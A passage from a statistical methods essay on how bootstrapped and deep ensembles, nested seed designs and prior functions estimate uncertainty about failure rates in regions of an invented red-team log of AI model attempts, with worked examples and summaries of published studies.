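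Getting an interval for a region would require refitting the trees to resamples of the five-response log, averaging the predictions over the region's target distribution, and checking that predicted rates match observed ones. The choice of estimator would still matter. Logistic regression on the same features found only 1.6 times as many hidden Qwen failures as random selection, well below the boosted trees, and refitting either model to a thousand resamples would not have revealed that gap.

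## Does the spread of an ensemble separate model uncertainty from sampling noise?

The members of a bootstrapped ensemble disagree because each learns from a different resample, which imitates sampling noise, and usually also because each has a different random seed. The variance due to seeds is one part of model uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble's spread either combines this variance with sampling noise or omits one of them. An analyst can separate the two by fitting several members, with different seeds, to each resample. The rest of model uncertainty, such as a badly chosen model class, affects every member alike, so neither part includes it.

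### Splitting the variance

Let r(D, s) be the failure rate that an estimator predicts for a region after fitting to log D with random seed s. If both the log and the seed vary, the law of total variance gives

Var(r) = Var_D( E_s[r | D] ) + E_D[ Var_s(r | D) ].

The first term, sampling noise, is the variance across logs of the prediction averaged over all possible seeds. The second term is the variance across seeds for a fixed log, averaged over logs. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, applied this split to neural networks and called the two terms data variability and procedural variability. In practice there is only one log, so bootstrap resamples of it replace fresh logs, and the first term becomes the resampling part.

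A deep ensemble fits several networks to the same log with different seeds, so its spread measures only seed variance. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced the method, trains each network on the full data because a bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and networks usually do better with more data. If an ensemble is bootstrapped with a new seed for each resample, its spread measures the sum of seed variance and sampling variance and doesn't show which is larger.

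Using the same seed for every resample isolates sampling noise only if the seed shifts the predictions by the same amount each time. If it raises the prediction on one resample and lowers it on another, that variation stays in the spread. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 networks that approximate physical simulations. Their first experiment combined 50 training sets with the same 15 initialisations. Some initialisations tended to give similar errors on every training set, so seeds do have consistent effects. But they caution that their calculation puts any interaction between data and initialisation into a residual, where it mixes with other randomness in training.

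### Fitting several seeds to each resample

A nested design avoids this problem by using fresh seeds throughout.

1. Draw B resamples of the log.
2. Fit S members to each resample, each with its own seed, and compute each member's average prediction for the region.
3. Compute the variance among the S members of each resample, and average it over the resamples. This is the seed variance.
4. Average the S predictions within each resample, and compute the variance of the B resample means.
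5. Subtract the seed variance divided by S. The remainder is the resampling variance.

The subtraction is needed because an average over S seeds still contains 1/S of the seed variance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) studies the resulting bias in simulations generally.

Suppose an analyst fits neural networks to the invented log, with five seeds per resample, and they predict a failure rate of about 2% for region B. The seed variance is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the variance of the resample means is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The resampling variance is then

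1.8 × 10⁻⁵ − (4.0 × 10⁻⁵)/5 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

These two variances determine the variance of any estimate the analyst might report. For the average of m members fitted to the original log, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, give

variance of the average = resampling variance + seed variance / m.

| Quantity | Variance | Standard deviation |
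|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise alone | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.32 points |
| Seed variance alone, the spread of a deep ensemble | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.63 points |
| Mixed spread, with one seed per resample | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.71 points |
| Average of ten members fitted to the original log | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 points |

Adding members reduces the seed part of the variance but not the resampling part, because all members train on the same log. With 100 members, the variance would still be 1.04 × 10⁻⁵.

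The mixed spread is the right measure for someone who fits a single network and reports its prediction. For the ten-member average, it gives an interval almost twice as wide as it should be. Dividing the deep ensemble's standard deviation by √10 makes the interval too narrow, because it wrongly treats the members as independent measurements of the failure rate. The resulting standard error is 0.20 points, when the correct value is 0.37.

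An analyst can also get the interval for a ten-member average without subtraction, by fitting ten seeds to each resample and taking percentiles of the resample means. The variance of those means is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, in units of 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues call this "bootstrap on a deep ensemble" and consider it barely feasible for neural networks, since 1,000 resamples would require 10,000 fits. They also point out that the two kinds of variation depend on each other, because the seed variance changes with the data. Their 2021 draft assumed the two were uncorrelated, but they later dropped that assumption as too restrictive.

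Estimating the split takes fewer fits. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) describes an earlier nested estimator for which the best number of inner repetitions, here seeds, stays bounded as the computing budget grows. Extra computing should therefore go mostly into more resamples. In the region B example, five seeds per resample is best if both kinds of variation roughly follow a bell curve. With 1,000 fits, the standard error of the estimated resampling variance is 0.18 × 10⁻⁵ for 200 resamples with five seeds each and 0.34 × 10⁻⁵ for 20 resamples with 50 seeds each. With only 20 resamples of five seeds, the standard error is 0.58 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate will occasionally be negative.

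### How large each part is in practice

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both parts on four classification tasks, using entropy in place of variance. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when p is one half. They measure an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of its average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If every member predicts 50%, the difference is zero, because the members agree that the outcome is a coin flip. If half of them predict 0% and half predict 100%, the difference is as large as it can be.

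This quantity also splits in two:

resampling part = H(overall mean) − average over resamples of H(resample mean),

seed part = average over resamples of [ H(resample mean) − average over seeds of H(member's prediction) ].

A deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is the expression in square brackets, computed on the original data instead of a resample.

When the predictions vary only a little, each part is approximately the corresponding variance divided by 2p(1 − p). The ratio of the two parts for a single input is therefore about the same with entropy as with variance. But the same variance produces almost 13 times as much epistemic uncertainty at a failure rate of 2% as at 50%, so ranking regions by entropy gives more priority to disagreement about rare failures than ranking them by variance does.

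For each task, Jain and Bates trained a deep ensemble on the full data, drew as many resamples as the ensemble had members, and trained another deep ensemble on each resample. With ten members per ensemble, that makes 110 networks. They used fractional random weights instead of ordinary resampling, so every network learned from every example.

| Task | Training examples | Members per ensemble | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part |
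|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 classes) | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News (news articles, 4 topics) | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test examples. In every task, the seed part was larger, and the deep ensemble's uncertainty was close to it. The ensemble's uncertainty and the seed part also ranked the test examples similarly, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

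The resampling ratios are probably too high. Jain and Bates describe estimating each expectation with a plain average, which doesn't remove the excess that step 5 of the nested design subtracts. This raises the ratio by about 1/S, or 0.10 with ten seeds and 0.25 with four. Subtracting 1/S would leave about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News. The lower ratios would strengthen their conclusion that seeds matter more than sampling.

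Jain and Bates infer that developers may reduce uncertainty more by training a bigger ensemble than by collecting more data. But for anyone who reports the ensemble's average, adding members soon stops helping, and further reductions require more data. Ten members already cut the seed part to a tenth, and at the corrected ratios, sampling noise then makes up between 52% and 82% of what remains.

### Why another group calls such estimates incomplete

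Jiménez and colleagues obtained measurements very similar to those of Jain and Bates, although their claim that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete seems to contradict that work. They divided about 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict a trip's duration on a logarithmic scale. Their averages imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random seeds. The variance from the data was therefore 0.34 times the variance from seeds, which is within the range that Jain and Bates reported before any correction. A deep ensemble's variance was 0.0083, which is 86% of the variance from seeds but only 64% of the total.

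The two groups agree that deep ensembles measure seed variance, which is usually the larger part. Jain and Bates emphasise what the ensemble captures, while Jiménez and colleagues emphasise what it omits. They differ in substance on the accuracy of the bootstrap and the treatment of systematic error.

Jain and Bates judge deep ensembles by comparing them with a bootstrap estimate, so their experiments cannot reveal an error in the bootstrap. Jiménez and colleagues tested the bootstrap against fresh data. They generated 20 datasets from a curve with a known formula and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training examples per dataset, the predictions had an average variance of 0.041. A deep ensemble's variance was 0.007 and a bootstrapped ensemble's was 0.006, although in theory the bootstrap should have included both parts. With 500 examples, the variance was 0.013 across the fresh datasets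 and 0.003 for the bootstrapped ensemble.

Some of this gap may come from the setup. Each bootstrap member trained on a sample only 60% as large as the dataset, and the ensembles sometimes trained for less time than the networks that supplied the reference value. Jiménez and colleagues also attribute the gap to a more general limitation of the bootstrap, which can only reuse the data in the dataset and is only approximate when the dataset is small.

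The two papers differ on systematic error because they define epistemic uncertainty differently. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the ideal Bayesian one as data accumulate, provided that the model class contains the true function, which rules out systematic error from a wrong model class. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic for neural networks, and that the theoretical link between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference weakens when there is little data. Jiménez and colleagues count systematic error as epistemic. In their simulations, it was often larger than the ensemble's uncertainty estimate and largely unrelated to it, and more data made the networks more confident even where their predictions were still wrong.

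Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating an ensemble's uncertainty estimate as a lower bound and checking for systematic error separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. This interpretation is better for safety claims because an upper limit on a failure rate is useless if it omits a large source of error.

### What changes with a small log and rare failures

None of these experiments resembles a log with 41 failures in 2,080 attempts. The closest is ISIC, which has two classes and 900 training images. It had the largest resampling part, and its deep ensemble matched the seed part least well. This suggests that sampling noise matters more in small logs, though one dataset is weak evidence.

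*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) reports a similar result, using outcomes simulated from data on protein structure. The experiment trained 50 networks on identical outcomes and 50 on separately simulated ones, and used the difference in variance to measure sampling noise. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, sampling noise was the larger part of the variance. This measure is conservative because it redraws only the outcomes, and a new red-team log would contain different inputs too. An analyst with 2,080 attempts should therefore measure how much variance comes from each source and not assume that most of it comes from the seeds.

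The split also determines whether a deep ensemble's raw spread is wide enough by accident. For an average of m members, the spread among members is at least as large as the true variance of the average if

resampling variance ≤ (1 − 1/m) × seed variance.

With ten members, the interval is wide enough if the resampling variance is at most 0.9 times the seed variance, as it is in all four of Jain and Bates's tasks. The spread contains ten times as much seed variance as the average does, and this surplus makes up for the missing sampling noise. In a small log where sampling noise dominates, the surplus is too small and the interval is too narrow.

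Averages over a whole test set are also easier to assess than single predictions. When Yen and colleagues recorded each training output at 75 or more points, most ensembles trained on a single dataset estimated the distribution of overall error to within about 10%. Many of the same ensembles were less accurate for individual test cases. A region with 40 of the log's 2,080 attempts is probably closer to an individual case than to a whole test set.

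Even a correct split can be misleading in a thinly tested region. The resampling variance in the region B example was 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost exactly what one would get by pooling 2,040 attempts with a failure rate of 2%:

0.02 × 0.98 / 2,040 = 0.96 × 10⁻⁵.

The networks therefore treat B's attacks much like A's. The variance of B's observed rate, from its 40 attempts, is 61 × 10⁻⁵, about 60 times the resampling variance. The small resampling variance means that B's verdicts have little influence on the prediction. That small variance is evidence about B's failure rate only if A's attempts are relevant to B.

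If the networks do rely on B's verdicts, the variance is still a poor summary, because the resample means then depend heavily on B's single failure. An interval of two standard errors either side therefore has the same faults as the normal interval.

### Cheaper ways to estimate the two parts

Sluijterman and colleagues designed a method, Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, that estimates both parts with only 30% more training than a deep ensemble.

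1. Train M networks on the same data with different seeds. Each predicts a mean outcome and a noise variance for every input. Save a copy of each network 70% of the way through training.
2. For each network, simulate new outcomes for the training inputs from a bell curve with the mean and variance that the network predicts.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the simulated outcomes.
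4. Estimate sampling noise as the average squared difference between each network's original and retrained predictions. Estimate seed variance from the differences among the original M networks.

Training from scratch on the simulated outcomes would add seed variance again. A network that restarts late is much more likely to settle near its earlier solution, so the change in its prediction mostly reflects the new outcomes. The interval is

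average prediction ± t × √(sampling noise + seed variance / M),

where t comes from a t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. With five networks and a 95% interval, t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which allows for estimating the variances from so few networks.

Sluijterman and colleagues tested the new method on eight simulated problems based on standard regression datasets, generating 100 new sets of outcomes for each and computing 80% intervals. The new method's coverage was closer to 80% than a deep ensemble's on seven of the eight. An ordinary bootstrap with one network per resample did worse than both on all eight. In the simulation based on concrete strength, coverage for individual inputs typically missed 80% by 16 percentage points with the new method, 29 with a deep ensemble and 57 with the ordinary bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap's intervals there were nearly as wide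 as the new method's, so its poor coverage more likely came from its networks learning from fewer distinct examples, which often made their prediction errors about 20% larger.

The separate estimates were also fairly accurate. On three of four problems, the sum of the sampling and seed variances was within 5% of the total variance that the researchers measured with freshly simulated outcomes. On the fourth, the sum was about 20% too high.

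Sluijterman and colleagues restrict the method to regression because it needs separate predictions of the mean and the noise, and a classifier gives only a set of probabilities. They also consider confidence intervals less relevant for classifiers, where the main challenge is making the probabilities accurate. The method therefore can't be applied directly to a red-team log, because its verdicts are yes or no.

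An analyst could try to adapt the method by simulating verdicts from a network's predicted probabilities. But when failures are rare, the simulated verdicts would often contain no useful variation. If a network predicts a failure rate of 0.5% throughout region C, 82% of its simulated logs will have no failures in C's 40 attempts. A network that has memorised the log, predicting 100% for the 41 failures and 0% for everything else, will simulate the same verdicts every time. The estimated sampling noise will then be close to zero, even though the network's predictions depend heavily on the particular log it was trained on.

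Huang and colleagues instead remove the seed variance. After training a network on the data, they train a second one from the same starting weights on artificial outcomes, such as all zeros. If the outcomes are all zeros, any nonzero prediction from the second network comes from its starting weights, and subtracting it from the first network's prediction removes the effect of those weights. In theory, the subtraction is exact for infinitely wide networks trained to minimise squared error. The analyst then needs to measure only sampling noise, which takes as few as four networks, two for the original data and two for one resample. With a single resample, however, the interval is very wide because the multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96.

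In their main simulations, the bootstrap version's 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% to 100% of repetitions. Those simulations had almost no outcome noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on values between about 0.2 and 1.6. A verdict with a 2% chance of failure has a standard deviation of 0.14, seven times the failure rate, so good coverage in the simulations is little reason to expect good coverage for rare failures.

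### Errors that every member shares

Even if a nested ensemble separates seed variance from sampling noise perfectly, it doesn't reveal an error that every member shares, because such an error doesn't change the differences between them. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) makes this point about flaws in network architecture, which affect every training run similarly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

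Such an error can be far larger than anything the ensemble measures. If region B's true failure rate is 8% and every member predicts about 2%, the squared error is 360 × 10⁻⁵, more than 250 times the variance of the ten-member average. Members can share errors because they learn from the same features, the same judge's verdicts and inputs chosen by the same attackers.

In regression, a shared error also raises the noise estimate. Jiménez and colleagues found that when a network's mean prediction is wrong, its estimate of the noise rises to account for the misses. Yes-or-no verdicts have no separate noise estimate, because the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted rate. This variance is 0.020 at the predicted 2% but would be 0.074 at the true 8%, so the error makes B's responses look more predictable than they are.

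An analyst can reveal some shared errors by repeating the whole procedure with other model classes, such as boosted trees and logistic regression alongside neural networks. But because the analyst picks these classes by hand, the variance among them has no known relation to the error of any one, and the analyst can't convert it into a confidence interval with a stated coverage. All the models also learn from the same verdicts, so they can share any errors in those verdicts.

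In tests by Sluijterman and colleagues, the networks shared a large bias for some inputs, and the intervals there had low coverage even though the method accounts for both seeds and sampling. They conclude that such confidence intervals cannot be trusted in regions with little training data.

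## What does ensemble spread show where there are no attempts or no failures?

Region C has 40 attempts without a failure, region D has no attempts, and some logs contain no failures in any region. In all three cases, the members of a bootstrapped ensemble can agree closely without good reason. If the log contains no failures, every member learns to predict none. In C, the members learn partly from C's failure-free attempts and partly from failures in similar regions, in proportions that depend on the features. In D, they have no examples and must extrapolate, so their predictions depend on how each one does so.

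### A log without any failures

Suppose all 2,080 attempts in the invented log had ended without a failure. Every resample would then contain only non-failures, and every member would learn to predict a failure rate near zero for every input, including those in D. Any remaining spread would come from differences between seeds and from stopping training before the predictions reached zero. Counting would give a more cautious answer, with a one-sided upper limit of 0.14% for the tested inputs as a whole and a possible rate for D of anything from 0 to 100%.

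*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) makes this argument about agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent has only ever received zero reward, it can train any number of networks on any number of resamples, and none will learn to predict a positive reward. The agent then has no reason to try anything new. A red team that trusted such an ensemble would similarly conclude that the untested regions were safe and leave them untested.

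Their remedy gives each member a prior function, a fixed random function that training cannot change.

1. For member k, draw a random function pₖ, such as a neural network with random weights, and freeze it.
2. Resample the log, or add random noise to its outcomes.
3. Train a second network fₖ so that the sum fₖ + pₖ fits the altered data.
4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

For failure rates, each member adds fₖ and pₖ on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. Where data are plentiful, training makes fₖ cancel pₖ, so the members agree. Far from the data, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the members can differ even if every logged outcome was zero.

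For linear models with bell-curve noise, Osband and colleagues prove that each member is an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible models given the prior and the data. The proof requires noise of the right size in step 2, prior functions drawn from the analyst's actual prior, and a matching penalty on the size of fₖ. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. In one series of artificial games, each game rewarded only one sequence of moves, up to 60 moves long, and the number of games random play would need to find it doubles with each extra move. A bootstrapped ensemble with prior functions found the sequence in a number of games that grew roughly as the cube of its length, while an ensemble without them failed on the longer games.

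### Region C, where the failures are elsewhere

C's attempts produced no failures, but the log contains 41 failures from A and B. Osband and colleagues illustrate a similar situation with 11 points on a line, where the outcome is 5 at the rightmost point and zero at the other ten. A bootstrapped ensemble's predictions spread widely to the right of the data, because an ordinary resample has a 35% chance of omitting the only non-zero point. To the left of the data, where the nearest outcomes are all zero, the ensemble has almost no spread. A deep ensemble, whose members all train on the full data, has almost no spread on either side.

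The features determine how closely C resembles the left-hand side of this example. If they cannot distinguish C's attacks from those in A and B, C gets almost the same pooled interval as B did, 1.4% to 2.6%. If a feature identifies C, an ordinary logistic regression predicts zero in every resample. With Firth's penalty, it predicts 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of C's attempts in the resample. Since n is usually between 28 and 53, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.7%. Its width reflects only the variation in n across resamples. The exact interval from C's counts runs from 0% to 8.8%.

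Prior functions help little in C. A network with enough capacity learns to cancel its prior function wherever it has attempts to fit, so the ensemble members agree on C's tested inputs whether there are 40 attempts without a failure or 4,000. In the linear proof, noise added to the outcomes makes the members differ when there is little data, but resampling outcomes that are all zero adds no noise.

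One fix is to combine invented observations with fractional random weights. The analyst adds one invented failure and one invented non-failure to C, then draws a new weight for every entry from an exponential distribution for each ensemble member. In a logistic regression with a separate marker for each region and no penalty, the members' predictions for C then reproduce the Bayesian interval for a uniform prior, 0.06% to 8.6%.

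### Region D and Young's two-region example

No resample contains an attempt from D. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison between a new input and the training inputs. It reveals unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond to them differently, and someone has to check that by experiment. A decision tree, for example, assigns D's inputs to the same branches as some of the tested attempts and repeats the predictions it makes there, so its spread in D is no wider than in those tested regions. A logistic regression extends a trend, so small differences in slope between members move their predictions further apart with distance from the data. We cannot tell from the log which of these spreads is closer to the real uncertainty about D.

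Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that an ensemble can become certain about a region with no training data when it should not. In the example, all the training data come from one region, where each outcome is a fair coin flip. A single hidden coin flip, J, sets the rate in a second region to either 10% or 90% and has no effect on the first. If we read these rates as failure rates, the second region corresponds to D.

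1. Data from the tested region look the same whichever way J fell, so no amount of them reveals anything about J.
2. To someone who does not know J, the next outcome in the untested region has a 50% chance of being a failure. The entropy of this prediction is ln 2, or 0.6931 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms.
3. To someone who knows J, the chance is 10% or 90%, and the entropy is 0.3251 nats either way. The difference of 0.3681 nats (after rounding) is the epistemic uncertainty by the standard measure, the mutual information between J and the outcome. It stays at this value however large the log grows.
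4. Attempts in the untested region remove it quickly. After k of them, at most 0.6^k nats remain on average, which is less than 0.01 after ten attempts.

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young shows that this definition conflicts with the standard measure, which counts the 0.3681 nats as epistemic even though more data of the same kind never reduce them. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from somewhere else. If A, B and C provide no information about D's failure rate, all the epistemic uncertainty about that rate is of the second kind.

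### When well-trained members agree

In Young's example, if an ensemble represented the uncertainty faithfully, half its members would predict 10% for the untested region and half would predict 90%. The entropy measure of disagreement that Jain and Bates used would then be 0.3681 nats.

Young proves that good training prevents this for one kind of predictor, which learns from an endless supply of new problems, each with a new J and new data. Because J can't be learned from the data, 50% is the only prediction that minimizes average loss in the untested region. Every member therefore approaches 50% as training continues, whatever its random seed. Disagreement among the members falls to zero even though the real uncertainty does not change.

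In the accompanying experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Each network received 12 coin flips from the tested region and had to predict an outcome in the other region. The uncertainty calculated from the networks' disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the true value was 0.3681 nats throughout. The disagreement after 10 steps came from the networks' random starting weights, so the early figure does not show that the ensembles partly captured the true uncertainty.

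Comparing predicted rates with observed ones across many such problems would not reveal this error, because overall half the outcomes in the untested region are failures, as the ensemble members predict. But in any single problem the true failure rate is 10% or 90%, and an interval concentrated around 50% excludes both.

### When the starting weights set the spread

A red team usually fits its ensemble to a single log, which does not meet the conditions of that proof. Young's second result is closer to this situation and concerns linear models with more coefficients than data points. The models are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients step by step until the model fits the data exactly. Each member starts from random coefficients with a standard deviation of α.

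Gradient descent changes the coefficients only in directions in which the training inputs provide information. In all other directions, each member keeps its random starting values. For a new input x,

variance among the members = α² × ‖x⊥‖²,

where x⊥ is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. If the true coefficients come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ² × ‖x⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the size of the starting weights quadruples the variance without any new evidence. In simulations with 60 coefficients and 20 data points, the variance among 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, for values of α from about 0.03 to 10.

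Young concludes that the spread reflects the training procedure and that the real uncertainty does not appear in the formula. This is a sound objection to using the spread as the width of an interval, but the spread can still rank inputs by uncertainty. The ensemble's variance and the correct variance are both proportional to ‖x⊥‖², so the ranking would be right even if α were wrong. This holds exactly only for linear models and a prior that treats all directions alike.

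Practical networks have tuned starting weights and usually stop training early, so Young places them between the two extremes. Together, the two proofs rule out any general guarantee that an ensemble's spread will have the right width in D, but neither shows how a particular ensemble will behave there.

### A region with a handful of attempts

Young also considers what happens when a small share η of the data comes from the otherwise untested region. With n attempts in total, the expected number in that region is nη. If this is 0.78 or less, at least 0.092 nats, a quarter of the original uncertainty, remains. In a log of 2,080 attempts, this applies to any region that receives fewer than about one in 2,700 attempts.

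The remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − 0.4η)^n nats. This bound falls below 0.01 nats once nη reaches about 11.5, so the total number of attempts needed grows as 1/η. About 1,150 attempts are enough if the region receives 1% of them, and about 11,500 if it receives 0.1%.

Failure rates of 10% and 90% are unusually easy to tell apart. If J instead sets the region's rate to 2% or 8%, then by the same kind of bound, it takes about 440 attempts in the region to reduce the uncertainty about which rate is right to 0.01 nats. If 0.1% of all attempts fall in the region, that means about 440,000 attempts in total.

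### How well spread ranks unfamiliar inputs

Ranking areas by ensemble spread requires less of the ensemble than calculating an interval does, and the ranking can still help a red team decide where to look next. The usual argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ensembles of five networks that classified photographs. The spread was wider on photographs from new sources, but each network's own uncertainty was also higher there. Among photographs on which single networks were equally uncertain, the spread was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

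For a yes-or-no verdict, a single estimator's uncertainty depends only on the failure rate it predicts. If the result carried over to red-teaming, an input in D with a predicted rate of 2% would have about the same spread as an input in A with the same prediction. The spread would add no evidence that nobody had tested D. Abe and colleagues advised caution in using ensembles to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

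Their unfamiliar photographs differed only mildly from the training data. They showed the same kinds of object, but came from a new collection or had added blur or fog. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested stranger images in *probly*. They trained networks on ImageNet and measured how well the networks' uncertainty separated ImageNet photographs from images of textures and of wild plants and animals. A deep ensemble was clearly better at this than a single network, but a single network was highly competitive at identifying which predictions on ordinary ImageNet photographs were likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, of three measures of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, but that this could depend on how the images differed.

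Evidence from language models also favours ensembles. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that ensemble spread was wider on chess games, chemical notation, music and machine-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text. They also ranked passages by how far a model's predictions were from those of a stronger reference model. For the larger public models, ensemble spread predicted this ranking better than a single model's own uncertainty did. This is evidence against Abe and colleagues' broader conclusion that an ensemble offers nothing a suitable single model lacks.

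Ensembles did badly in other recent tests. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) used traffic speeds measured at some points of a road network to predict speeds at others. The uncertainty of a five-member ensemble was low across the whole network and sometimes rose at points in the training data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points have similar values, became less certain away from the measurements, as it should. On a log-loss score where lower is better, the Gaussian process scored 0.98 and the ensemble 2.39. Predicting the same bell curve everywhere scored 1.37.

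Vieira and colleagues attribute the members' excessive agreement to the way graph networks average information from neighbouring points, so other estimators may do better. But in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a study of simulated fluid flow, a deep ensemble was overconfident at the border of its training data, though it followed the trend in uncertainty outside that range fairly well. An ensemble could be similarly overconfident in a thinly tested region next to a heavily tested one.

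More testing elsewhere can make the ranking worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate, because the range of plausible models narrows. Another 20,000 attempts in region A could therefore reduce the spread in D even if D remained untested.

### Why a useful ranking can still give a narrow interval

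Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a typical ensemble member's avoidable error into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is the error removed by combining the members' predictions, and it grows with their disagreement. The invisible part is the avoidable error that remains in the combined prediction, including mistakes all the members share. An ensemble can therefore rank inputs well by the visible part without showing how large the invisible part is. They estimated that the visible share grew with model size, at a rate that depended on how much of the error was unavoidable.

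Ensemble members that share part of their training disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained members together before separating them. A curve fitted to the results implied that separating halfway through training removes 63% of the spread found among fully independent models, and that separating with a tenth of training left removes 82%. LoRA ensembles, whose members share a trained model and differ only in small added components, had between a quarter and half the spread of full models that separated at the same point. A red team that fine-tunes its estimators from one pretrained language model should probably expect a narrow spread in D for this reason alone.

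### The width that a prior function supplies

Prior functions can ensure that the members disagree in D, but the analyst decides by how much. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) multiplies each prior function by a prior scale, which it describes as controlling the prior belief about uncertainty. For example, suppose the trained parts of all members extrapolate a failure rate of 2% to D. Each prior function then shifts the log-odds throughout D by a random amount drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the prior scale.

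| Prior scale | 95% interval for region D |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% only |
| 0.5 | 0.8% to 5.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 12.7% |
| 2 | 0.04% to 50.7% |

The log is the same in every row. Osband and colleagues found that an agent learning to balance a pole settled early on standing still when the prior scale was small, and took longer to learn from its data when the scale was large.

The shape of the prior function also matters. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted ensembles to clusters of points with gaps between them. Both a plain ensemble and one with the usual random networks as prior functions had almost no spread in the gaps. The random networks were nearly straight lines, so fitting the clusters on either side of a gap largely cancelled them inside the gap too. When the researchers replaced the networks with sums of random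 cosine waves, which have a chosen length scale (the distance over which the function changes appreciably), the spread grew with distance from the data.

The length scale also affects a region's estimated failure rate, because each member averages its predictions over the region. The intervals in the table assume that a prior function raises or lowers all of D together. If it changed so quickly that neighbouring inputs had unrelated values, the rises and falls would average out within each member. With a prior scale of 1, every member would then predict about 3.1% for D, and the interval would shrink almost to a point. An analyst who reports an interval for D from such an ensemble should therefore also report the prior scale and the length scale.

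### When prior functions and bootstrapping each help

An interval for a region depends on how the predictions for many inputs vary together. Suppose one region is known to have a failure rate of 5%, and another is equally likely to have a rate of 0% or 10%. The next attempt has a 5% chance of failure in either region. But the chance that 40 attempts produce no failures is 13% in the region with the known rate and 51% in the other. Only a joint prediction, which covers several outcomes at once, can distinguish the two regions.

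*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping. On artificial classification problems, none was distinguishable from a single network when scored on one outcome at a time, but prior functions greatly improved joint predictions of several outcomes. They also improved joint predictions on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

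Bootstrapping helped when the same prior scale and other settings had to be used for all the artificial problems, and when some outcomes were noisier than others. Dwaracherla and colleagues created this uneven noise by changing a quarter of the labels in some classes. Bootstrapping added nothing when the noise was uniform and they tuned the prior scale separately for each problem. On CIFAR-10, a version that dropped half the examples from each ensemble member's training data made predictions worse.

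Noise in a red-team log is rarely uniform, because the variance of one verdict rises from 0.02 at a failure rate of 2% to 0.25 at 50%. Bootstrapping is therefore probably worth keeping alongside prior functions.

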